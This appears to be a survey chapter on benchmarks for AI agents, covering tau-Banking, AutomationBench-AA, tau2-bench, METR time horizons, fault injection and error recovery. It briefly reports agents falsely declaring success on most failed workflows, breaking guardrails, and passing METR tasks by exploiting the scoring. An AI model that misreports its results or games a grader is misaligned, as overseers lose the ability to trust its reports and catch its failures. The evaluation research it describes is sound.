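*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) extends τ-bench to a setting where the agent must discover both the rules and some of its tools. Its new domain, τ-Banking, is part of Sierra's τ³-bench. The agent works in customer support at a financial company, and τ-Banking replaces the short policy in the original τ-bench prompt with a library of 698 documents (about 195,000 tokens) on accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and between nine and ten tool calls.

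The agent starts with 14 tools. The names and arguments of another 51 appear only in the documents. To use one of these, the agent must find its description, then pass its name and arguments to a general-purpose calling tool. An agent that never finds the procedure for ordering a replacement card can't order one, even if it understands the request.

The documents can also change which action is correct. A customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's policy and the recent transactions mean the agent must cancel it. Another customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order given will fail.

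Shi and colleagues tried several ways of searching the library. Agents did best on average with a terminal, where they could search the documents as files using ordinary Unix commands. The researchers also ran every model without search, putting exactly the documents needed for each task in the prompt.

| Model | Searching by terminal | Given the right documents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
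| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 18 |

Sierra's announcement of the benchmark reported that the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of tasks. With the right documents supplied, GPT-5.2 solved 32.7%. The announcement also gives a figure of 40% with the documents supplied, but that is Claude Opus 4.5's score.

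The difference between the columns shows how much performance agents lose when they have to search for the right documents. This includes losses from failing to find the hidden tools, which the supplied documents describe, and from being distracted by irrelevant text. Irrelevant text has a substantial effect. When Shi and colleagues put the whole library in the prompt, the best models solved only about 12% of tasks. Failures that remain when an agent is given the right documents must have another cause, such as misreading a rule or combining two rules incorrectly. For every model in the table, these failures are much more common than those caused by search. Missing information is unlikely to explain them, because two reviewers had confirmed for each task that the supplied documents were sufficient.

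The agents still missed many of the documents they needed. With one common search method, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57% of them, and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off retrieved 28%. When the researchers had language models sort the failures by cause, about 23% involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. For example, when asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and never looked at the other accounts.

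Scores have since roughly doubled, to 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page from an independent testing firm.

### Whole workflows with guardrails

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced τ-Banking in its index of model ability with AutomationBench-AA, a version of AutomationBench. It uses 657 workflows that Zapier keeps private, covering finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. As in the original, the agent must search for the endpoints it needs. It can't ask questions, and it gets one attempt at each workflow, with at most 50 turns.

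Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides the benchmark's checks, nearly 12,000 in total, into two kinds. An objective is something the agent must bring about, such as an email to the right team. A guardrail is a condition that already holds at the start and must still hold at the end, such as the unchanged title of another meeting. The score over N workflows is

score = (1/N) × Σ fᵢgᵢ

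where fᵢ is the share of objectives completed in workflow i, and gᵢ is 1 if the agent violated no guardrail and 0 if it violated any. An agent that completes four of five objectives cleanly earns 0.8. If it completes all five but also posts the summary in the wrong channel, it earns nothing.

Without the zero, an agent could meet objectives by doing more than the task requires, for instance by emailing everyone in the company so that the right person is among them. Counting only violations would also be misleading. Gemma 3 27B, an old and small model, has the fewest violations of any model, at 0.00 per task, presumably because it changes very little.

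GPT-6 Astra led in September with a score of 68.5%, but Artificial Analysis also reported that it completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of workflows. In the rest, it therefore earned a little under half of the available credit on average. The 41.6% figure is probably more useful to an employer, because when a workflow has one objective missing, someone still needs to find out which, and the agent may not help with that. In April, Shepard and Salimans examined failed attempts by three leading models and found that the agent had declared success in 72% to 91% of them.

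In July, the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Claude Fable 5, completed 73% of objectives, but violations lowered its score by about 24 points to 48.6%. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon had completed 94% of objectives and scored 79.3%, with violations lowering its score by about 15 points.

The most recent figures for workflows completed in full come from Zapier's own leaderboard, where the best score in late November was 56.3%. This should be roughly comparable with the 41.6% from September, because Zapier and Artificial Analysis report almost the same full-completion score for Claude Fable 5.1 (31.4% and 32.1% respectively). The best score in April, when the benchmark appeared, was 9.9%, though Zapier may have revised some tasks since then.

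Progress has been uneven across departments. In July, agents did worst in finance, where they completed about a third of the objectives on average, compared with about 60% in support and operations. By November, the best model in finance completed 65% of workflows in full, but the best models in support and human resources completed 46% and 43%.

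## Planning over many steps

An agent trying to restore a customer's mobile data may face several faults at once, such as a phone in airplane mode and an account with roaming disabled. Planning includes splitting the goal into smaller ones, such as getting a signal and then getting data to flow, and putting them in a workable order, because nobody can test the data connection on a phone that has no signal. It also includes keeping track of what the agent has already tried, since pressing the same switch twice puts the phone back where it started, and revising the remaining steps if the expected fix changes nothing.

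Few benchmarks measure planning directly. Agents often choose one step at a time without writing down a plan, and checking only the final state gives credit for any route to the right result, including one found by chance. Designers therefore make tasks longer and infer planning ability from how quickly success rates fall as length increases. This inference is unreliable because longer tasks also give the agent more tool arguments to fill in and more text to read, and either can make it fail even when its plan is good.

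A more direct test is to give the agent the right plan and measure how much its score rises. Shepard and Salimans came close to this with their hint sheet for AutomationBench, but it gave clues about the arguments as well as the endpoints, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the plan alone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025), an extension of τ-bench, includes a cleaner comparison.

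### τ²-bench: tasks built from faults

In the original τ-bench, the simulated customer could only talk. τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. The agent has thirteen tools for the phone company's records and can, for example, enable roaming on a line. The customer has thirty tools for a simulated phone and can, for example, read the status bar or switch airplane mode on and off. The agent can't touch the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to do and ask what happened.

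Formally, this is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which two players act on a shared state that neither can fully observe. The state consists of the agent's database, the customer's database (here, the phone) and the history of the conversation. Only one player acts at a time, either by calling a tool or by sending a message.

Barres and colleagues wrote small faults by hand and let a program combine them into tasks. Each fault has three parts:

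- an initialisation, which creates the problem, such as `set_airplane_mode(True)`
- a solution, which lists the tool calls that fix it, here `toggle_airplane_mode()`
- an assertion, which tests the result, such as `assert_service_status("connected")`

The faults fall into fifteen groups, and faults in the same group are alternatives or can't occur together. To make a task, the program picks at most one fault from each group and joins their parts. It then checks that the combined solution works and that the problem persists until the solution's last step. The program produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers drew 114 for the benchmark, each with two to nine faults. The grader uses only the assertions, so an agent passes if the phone works at the end.

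Researchers can adjust difficulty by changing the number of faults, which they can't do with hand-written tasks. However, all ten tasks with eight or nine faults are about picture messages, while complaints about having no service have at most five faults, so a low score on the longest tasks could partly reflect the kind of complaint. Long tasks are also scarce, as only 18 of the 114 tasks have seven or more faults.

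In the first results, gpt-4.1 succeeded in 34% of telecom attempts, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. In telecom, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. These models are several generations old, and their scores are now useful mainly for showing how changing the test conditions affected performance.

In one variation, the agent received a ticket describing the problem and controlled both sets of tools, with no customer involved. Having to guide a customer lowered gpt-4.1's score by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25, which implies scores of roughly 52% and 67% when acting alone. Barres and colleagues attribute the loss to communication and coordination. Some of it may have a simpler cause, since the ticket also included the criteria for success, which an agent talking to a customer has to work out.

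The Oracle Plan variation, which isolates planning, brought the customer back but gave the agent the full sequence of tool calls for both sides. Both models improved, o4-mini more than gpt-4.1. The gain measures how much performance the agents lost by having to work out the steps themselves. In this domain, however, that work includes diagnosing the phone, and an agent could be good at ordering known repairs but poor at diagnosis.

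The researchers also tried a policy document with a detailed workflow for each type of complaint. It helped the agents slightly in the ordinary setting and when they acted alone. When the agents already had the exact sequence of calls, both models did worse with the workflow added, perhaps because two sets of directions were harder to follow than one.

Agents' success rates fell steadily as tasks got longer, and when a customer was involved, they were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Agents acting alone scored 30 to 40 points higher on short tasks but less than 20 points higher on long ones. They must therefore also have failed most of the long tasks, so talking to the customer was not the only difficulty.

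### How errors compound

Even an agent that plans well will often fail long tasks if it makes occasional mistakes. If it completes each step with probability p, every step must succeed, and mistakes are independent, then it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would therefore complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
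|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | about 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

The three entries of 61% in the lower rows show that halving the error rate, from 1% to 0.5%, lets the agent take twice as many steps at the same overall success rate, and cutting it to a tenth of its original value lets the agent take ten times as many. An improvement that is barely noticeable on a test of single tool calls can thus make a previously hopeless long task feasible.

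The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that no mistake can be corrected. It also requires a count of steps, but real tasks have no fixed number of steps because one agent may write a program in a single tool call and another in thirty.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

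To time people on its tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and resources as the agents (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. People typically make about four attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

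METR then runs the agent six times on each task, within a limit on tokens and time. Programs and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring, and METR rescores those. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. With β at about 0.69, the odds of success halve every time the task doubles in length.

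An agent with that slope and even odds of success on two-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of two hours. Its odds are two to one on one-hour tasks and four to one, or 80%, on half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fitted this pattern almost exactly in early 2025, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's typical multi-hour task resembles debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem. By contrast, METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. Debugging such a system requires planning, since later steps depend on earlier results, but it also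 requires programming skill, and the time horizon doesn't separate the two.

### Do agents have a half-life?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results looked like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. It's the compounding calculation again, with minutes in place of steps. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

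S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

and T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether an hour's work is one task or six ten-minute pieces, because only the total time counts.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives

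T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

The task length at which an agent succeeds 90% of the time is about a seventh of T₅₀, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99% success, the length is about a seventieth of T₅₀, so an agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes.

The constant-rate formula and METR's logistic curve give similar predictions for an agent with a two-hour horizon, except on long tasks:

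| Task length | Logistic curve (β ≈ 0.69) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

Ord judged that the two models fitted METR's data about equally well overall. He favoured the constant rate because it needs one number per agent instead of two. It predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while METR estimated 15. Ord reasonably counted this as agreement, given the noise in the data.

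Other evidence fits the model less well. Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them 3.1 times shorter. So agents fail short tasks more often than the model predicts. People do better on long tasks than it predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of one and a half hours. A constant failure rate would reduce their success rate to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%.

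One result for GPT-5 is even harder to reconcile with the simple version of the model, because it shows that tasks of similar length aren't equally hard for an agent. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each of those tasks had been about 50%, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same outcome only about 3% of the time.

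### Why unequal steps and recovery matter

When some steps are harder than others, an agent's success rate on one task can be a poor guide to its success on a longer one. An agent with a 99.9% chance of success on each of 99 easy steps and a 40% chance on one hard step completes the task about 36% of the time, almost the same as an agent with a 99% chance on each of 100 steps. If the task gains another 100 steps, each with a 99.9% chance for the first agent and 99% for the second, the first agent's success rate drops only to about 33%, while the second's drops to 13%. Squaring the first agent's 100-step success rate to predict its 200-step rate would badly underestimate it.

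The model also assumes that a mistake ends the attempt, which isn't true of an agent that can recover. If an agent with a 1% error rate notices and repairs half its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it gets better at repairing mistakes as it learns about the task, its failure rate will also fall during the attempt.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, k, for how the failure rate changes:

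S(t) = exp(−(t / s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale. When k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula is Ord's original one. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k were about 0.37 for people and below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. When k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, compared with 0.32 when k is 1.

The change matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the constant rate puts the 99% horizon at about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 puts it at about 37 seconds. METR's logistic curve gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer than the Weibull curve's, and fits the data slightly better. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

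The Weibull result could reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks, rather than an agent becoming less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Average success is then 49% on one-hour tasks and 46% on two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to have almost vanished, even though no task's rate has changed. By the second hour, the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the successes come from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

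Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's logistic curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during a task. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is within this range. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't show which of the three is right, because they all produce the same curve.

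Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information, and Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data. Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on, and the results for several of the strongest models suggested that they rise. But this interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be as a separate task.

Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b, and computes each new value as xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ. Starting from 2, with a₁ = 3 and b₁ = 1, the next value is 7. The task needs no planning because the prompt gives the whole procedure. Each 48-step chain begins with the same 24 steps as its shorter version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain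 ended there, but in only 573 when 24 more steps followed.

Most of the loss came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. Asking this model for more answers had little effect. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger loss, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate on those steps returned to the level of a short task.

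This counts against any formula that treats a step's difficulty as fixed. It also gives some support for splitting a long job into separate short ones, at least where someone can check the result passed from one to the next. But sums aren't agent work, and both models are small, so the size of the effect in agents that write software is unknown. It is also unknown whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a real task.

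### The trend and its error bars

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, and the 80% horizon every 204 days. At that pace, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year. More recent growth may be faster. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the newer task suite, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), or growth by a factor of about seven a year.

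GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by the end of that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March considered such forecasts much too conservative.

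The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than three and a half doublings above the lower end, which is over a year of progress even at the faster rate. Cotra gives two reasons for such wide intervals. First, the suite has few very long tasks, and their human times are more often guesses than measurements. Second, the best models now complete most of the suite. To find a 50% horizon, METR needs enough tasks on which the agent fails, and hardly any are left at that length.

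In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian noted in October that the chart's sequence of new models ended there. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues noted that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. A precise time horizon in hours would mean little for the leading models of late 2026.

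METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, added tasks to the suite to try to keep pace with newer models. Most of the revised estimates fell within the earlier error bars, but small choices in the analysis still affected the results. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

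Human times are another source of error. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even if it comes from a few people or an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if all the tasks were really twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that mainly affected the long tasks could still distort the trend. For example, METR's strongest human testers may have worked on the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

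Equal steps on METR's scale may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted held-out results more accurately than METR's. Part of the rapid early growth in METR's chart seems to have come from models passing through the two-to-30-minute range.

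The trend is also hard to extrapolate, because in the reanalysis that found a 4.3-month doubling time, four growth models fitted past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. According to the same reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. The disagreement can be this large partly because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. The length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a typical task can be far from the length at which its average success rate over easy and hard tasks is 80%.

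METR cautions that the people it times are new to each task, like a new employee or a freelancer, and that someone who already knew the project would often be faster. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled more in "messier" settings, where feedback was unclear or they had to look for relevant information. METR later found that agents succeed substantially less often when their work is judged on overall quality and not only on what a program can check.

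Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these differences are enormous in practice. He compared METR's horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own research work. He extrapolated METR's measure to 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies horizons of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

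However, Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on a different index, not from METR's measurements, and the figure is well above the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its own results unreliable. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the short tasks in a company's records were impossible for any agent, better planning could not produce an 80% horizon. The ratio of 133 is therefore a poor estimate of how much METR's tasks overstate agents' abilities, but the comparison is still a good reason not to equate a 12-hour horizon with a day and a half of an employee's ordinary work.

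## Noticing and recovering from errors

An agent that repairs half its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than one that repairs none, but repair takes several steps and the agent can fail at any of them. Suppose it has booked a customer onto the wrong flight. It must notice that something is wrong, perhaps because the customer objects to the date, and then find the cause, which could be a misread message or a search for the wrong day. It must then undo the booking or find a way around it, and tell the customer about anything it couldn't fix, such as a higher fare on the replacement.

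Most benchmarks don't record these steps separately. An end-state check gives a pass whether the agent recovered from a mistake or never made one, and a fail whether it admitted a problem or claimed success. Researchers who want to study recovery therefore have to cause errors deliberately or look for them in trajectories.

Agents can usually detect a tool's failure more easily than their own mistakes. A tool that fails usually returns an error message, such as a timeout. But if an agent sends a refund request with a valid number for the wrong order, it gets back an ordinary confirmation, and nothing in its context points to a problem. Rereading its own work may not help much either. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling agents from outside, cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting it without external feedback,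 and sometimes make it worse. That finding concerns reasoning problems and older models. An agent with tools can often get external feedback by looking up the record again, but only if it has a reason to check.

Some mistakes are also impossible to undo. Under τ-bench's airline policy, an agent can reverse most wrong bookings by cancelling them within 24 hours, but it can't remove a checked bag it has added. In retail, the agent can act only on pending or delivered orders, so it can't restore an order it has cancelled by mistake.

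### When the tools fail

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how agents cope with faulty tools by fault injection, which means making the tools fail on purpose. They ran 15 models on 165 GAIA questions and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each model attempted the tasks under normal conditions and again with faults, and its score was the ratio

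R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Because the score is a ratio, a weak agent can score as high as a strong one if the faults don't lower its success rate.

The researchers used a program between the agent and its tools to trigger faults on 20% of calls. Nine in ten of these faults were timeouts, server errors, refused connections or messages that the agent had made too many requests. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty responses, which are harder to recognise as faults. An empty response, for example, can look like a search with no results.

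Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and nearly as high on GAIA. In March 2026, the study's results page, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, listed thirteen agents. Twelve scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and the other scored 0.81. One agent that scored 1.00 succeeded in only 32.1% of ordinary attempts. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully, but found that some had more trouble with reworded instructions.

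The test was probably much easier than the 20% failure rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives any error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent receives a fault on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it would have about an 81% chance of receiving none, so even an agent that gave up at the first fault would score about 0.81. If the experiments ran as the pseudocode describes, a score near 1 is weak evidence that an agent can recover from faults.

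The pseudocode also makes retrying unusually safe, because when it returns a fault, it has not run the tool. On a real system, a refund request can time out after the refund has gone through, so an agent that retries without first checking the account may pay the customer twice.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults they test cover only some of the disruption agents meet in practice, and leave out, for example, new versions of a service's interface. An agent can get past a brief outage by retrying, but a lasting change like this requires it to revise its approach. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests lasting changes by altering the tools on MCP servers over several rounds. In its analysis, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made more errors after the changes. They made many redundant mistakes while working out by trial and error what still worked, but not noticeably more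 malformed calls. Adding tools and rewriting tool descriptions did the most damage, while removing tools made little difference.

### Steps that change data

Trial and error does little harm while an agent is only looking things up, but it becomes risky once the agent starts changing records. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the steps in τ-bench trajectories into mutating steps, which change the environment (for example by cancelling a booking or issuing a refund), and non-mutating steps, which only gather information. Mutating steps made up 14% to 18% of the total.

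For each attempt, the researchers calculated the difference between the number of mutating steps taken and the number in a correct solution. They did the same for non-mutating steps, then used logistic regression to estimate how each difference affected the odds of success. In the table below, an odds ratio of 0.5 would mean that each extra or missing step halves the odds.

| Model and domain | Odds ratio per mutating step | Odds ratio per non-mutating step |
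|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5, retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |

If Claude Sonnet 4 has an 80% chance of success on an airline task, or odds of four to one, one extra or missing change to the data multiplies the odds by 0.04 and lowers the chance to about 14%. One extra or missing lookup lowers the chance only from 80% to about 76%.

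Part of this contrast follows from how τ-bench grades attempts. An unnecessary lookup can't fail an attempt by itself because it doesn't alter the final database, but an unnecessary refund almost certainly will. The regression also uses only the number of changes the agent made, so an agent that returns the wrong item in a single call counts as having no deviation. It doesn't show where a mistake began either, such as when an agent refunds the wrong item because it misread the order earlier.

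Just before an agent changes data is a sensible time to check for earlier errors, and Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that does this. A second model inspects each proposed tool call and, if the call would change data, restates it in plain language and asks the user to confirm. The safeguard also inserts a short reminder of the rules before such calls and removes less relevant parts of the conversation from the agent's context.

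On a corrected version of the airline tasks, the safeguard raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.5% to 78.2%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.1% to 80.3% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. On the retail tasks, Qwen3-Thinking gained about 11 percentage points, GPT-5 gained less than two, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about one. The researchers also tested the safeguard's parts separately with Qwen3-Thinking. On the airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each added about ten points, and together they added about twenty. On the retail tasks, either one alone worked slightly better than both.

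These gains depend on a user who is available and pays attention. The simulated customer can check each proposal against a written instruction, but a real customer may approve a change without reading it closely. Even a simulated customer approved an exchange for the wrong lamp in the first τ-bench experiments. On SWE-bench, where the agent has nobody to ask, Cuadron and colleagues could use only the reminder, and Qwen3-Thinking improved from 42.6% to 45.1%.

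### Conversations that have already gone wrong

Confirmation is meant to prevent errors. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) turned τ-bench into a test of how agents recover from them. They kept 98 tasks (27 airline and 71 retail) and had a language model write six flawed openings for each, which gave 588 starting points. The same model, a second model and a person then checked the openings.

Every opening has three messages. In one example, a customer asks to "upgrade" a reservation, the agent assumes this means business class, and the customer replies, "That's not what I meant." The agent being tested then takes over and has to work out what went wrong. Half of the openings contain an ambiguous request like this one, an unclear "that" or "these", or a contradiction. In the other half, the customer wants something the agent can't provide, such as an aisle seat or a weather forecast, and asks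 whether the service is available.

To pass after an ambiguous request, the agent must file an internal report about the misunderstanding and then complete the customer's original task. After an unsupported request, it must transfer the customer to a human. Without help, agents built on two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never passed the ambiguous cases and passed about 20% of the unsupported ones.

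The near-zero result is weak evidence that the agents couldn't recover, because their policy never mentioned the report. The policy did mention transfers to a human, and Kim and colleagues suggest this is why the agents scored higher on unsupported requests.

Reasoning Inception (ReIn) uses a second model that reads the conversation and a list of known error types. If this model finds an error, it writes a short diagnosis and a recovery plan, which the harness inserts into the agent's context as if they were the agent's own reasoning. The agent's prompt and training stay the same. ReIn improved the agent's success with every diagnosing model the researchers tried, and it also helped with error types missing from the list. It worked better than putting the same instructions in the agent's prompt.

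Detecting the error was easier than recovering from it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both the diagnosing model and the agent, the diagnosing model flagged an error in all 27 airline openings with several possible readings, but the agent passed only 18.5%, 25.9% and 25.9% of those cases in three runs. Because every opening contained an error, the perfect detection rate doesn't show how often the model would raise false alarms.

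Some of the responses scored as failures look like reasonable service. One customer wanted both to keep a thermostat and to exchange it. The diagnosing model spotted the contradiction, and the agent apologised and began to sort out the request, but it failed because it didn't file the report. In another case, an agent offered a sick customer a choice between cancelling a flight under her travel insurance and speaking to a human. She chose to cancel, and the attempt failed because the plan required a transfer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's response might be valid in practice. Their scores therefore measure whether an agent follows a prescribed recovery plan, which is narrower than whether it solves the customer's problem.

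The plan also had to involve a tool. When the researchers replaced the internal report with an instruction to begin the reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience", the success rate was 0%, because the agent ignored the inserted thought and followed its original prompt.

### When one error blocks the rest

On a phone call, a mistake in the first minute can make the rest of the task impossible. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) adapts 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench for agents that listen and speak at the same time. A language model writes the customer's lines, and a speech program reads them aloud. The realistic condition adds accents, background noise, a poor connection and interruptions.

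In τ-bench's retail domain, the agent must first identify the customer. If it mishears one letter of an email address, the lookup fails. The agent then can't find the order or process the return, even if it would have done both correctly. Ray and colleagues found that identification was the main bottleneck in the failures they examined.

This error is easy to detect because the lookup fails at once. The agents had instructions to ask customers to spell names and email addresses letter by letter, and to ask again if identification failed. They often got the details wrong even after the customer had spelled them out, and some stopped responding after repeated failures. The retail policy also allows an agent to identify a customer by name and postal code instead of email, but that doesn't help if the agent can't get the name right either.

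The March 2026 paper reports these success rates:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, by text | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, by text | 54% |
| Three voice agents, clear audio | 31% to 51% |
| Three voice agents, realistic audio | 26% to 38% |

Mishearing explains only part of the gap between text and voice. GPT-5 can reason at length before it replies, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or so. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, did only slightly better than the best voice agent did on clear audio. Ray and colleagues examined 43 failures on clear audio, all on tasks that two text models had completed. They attributed 13 to the agent's faulty logic and 10 to faulty transcription.

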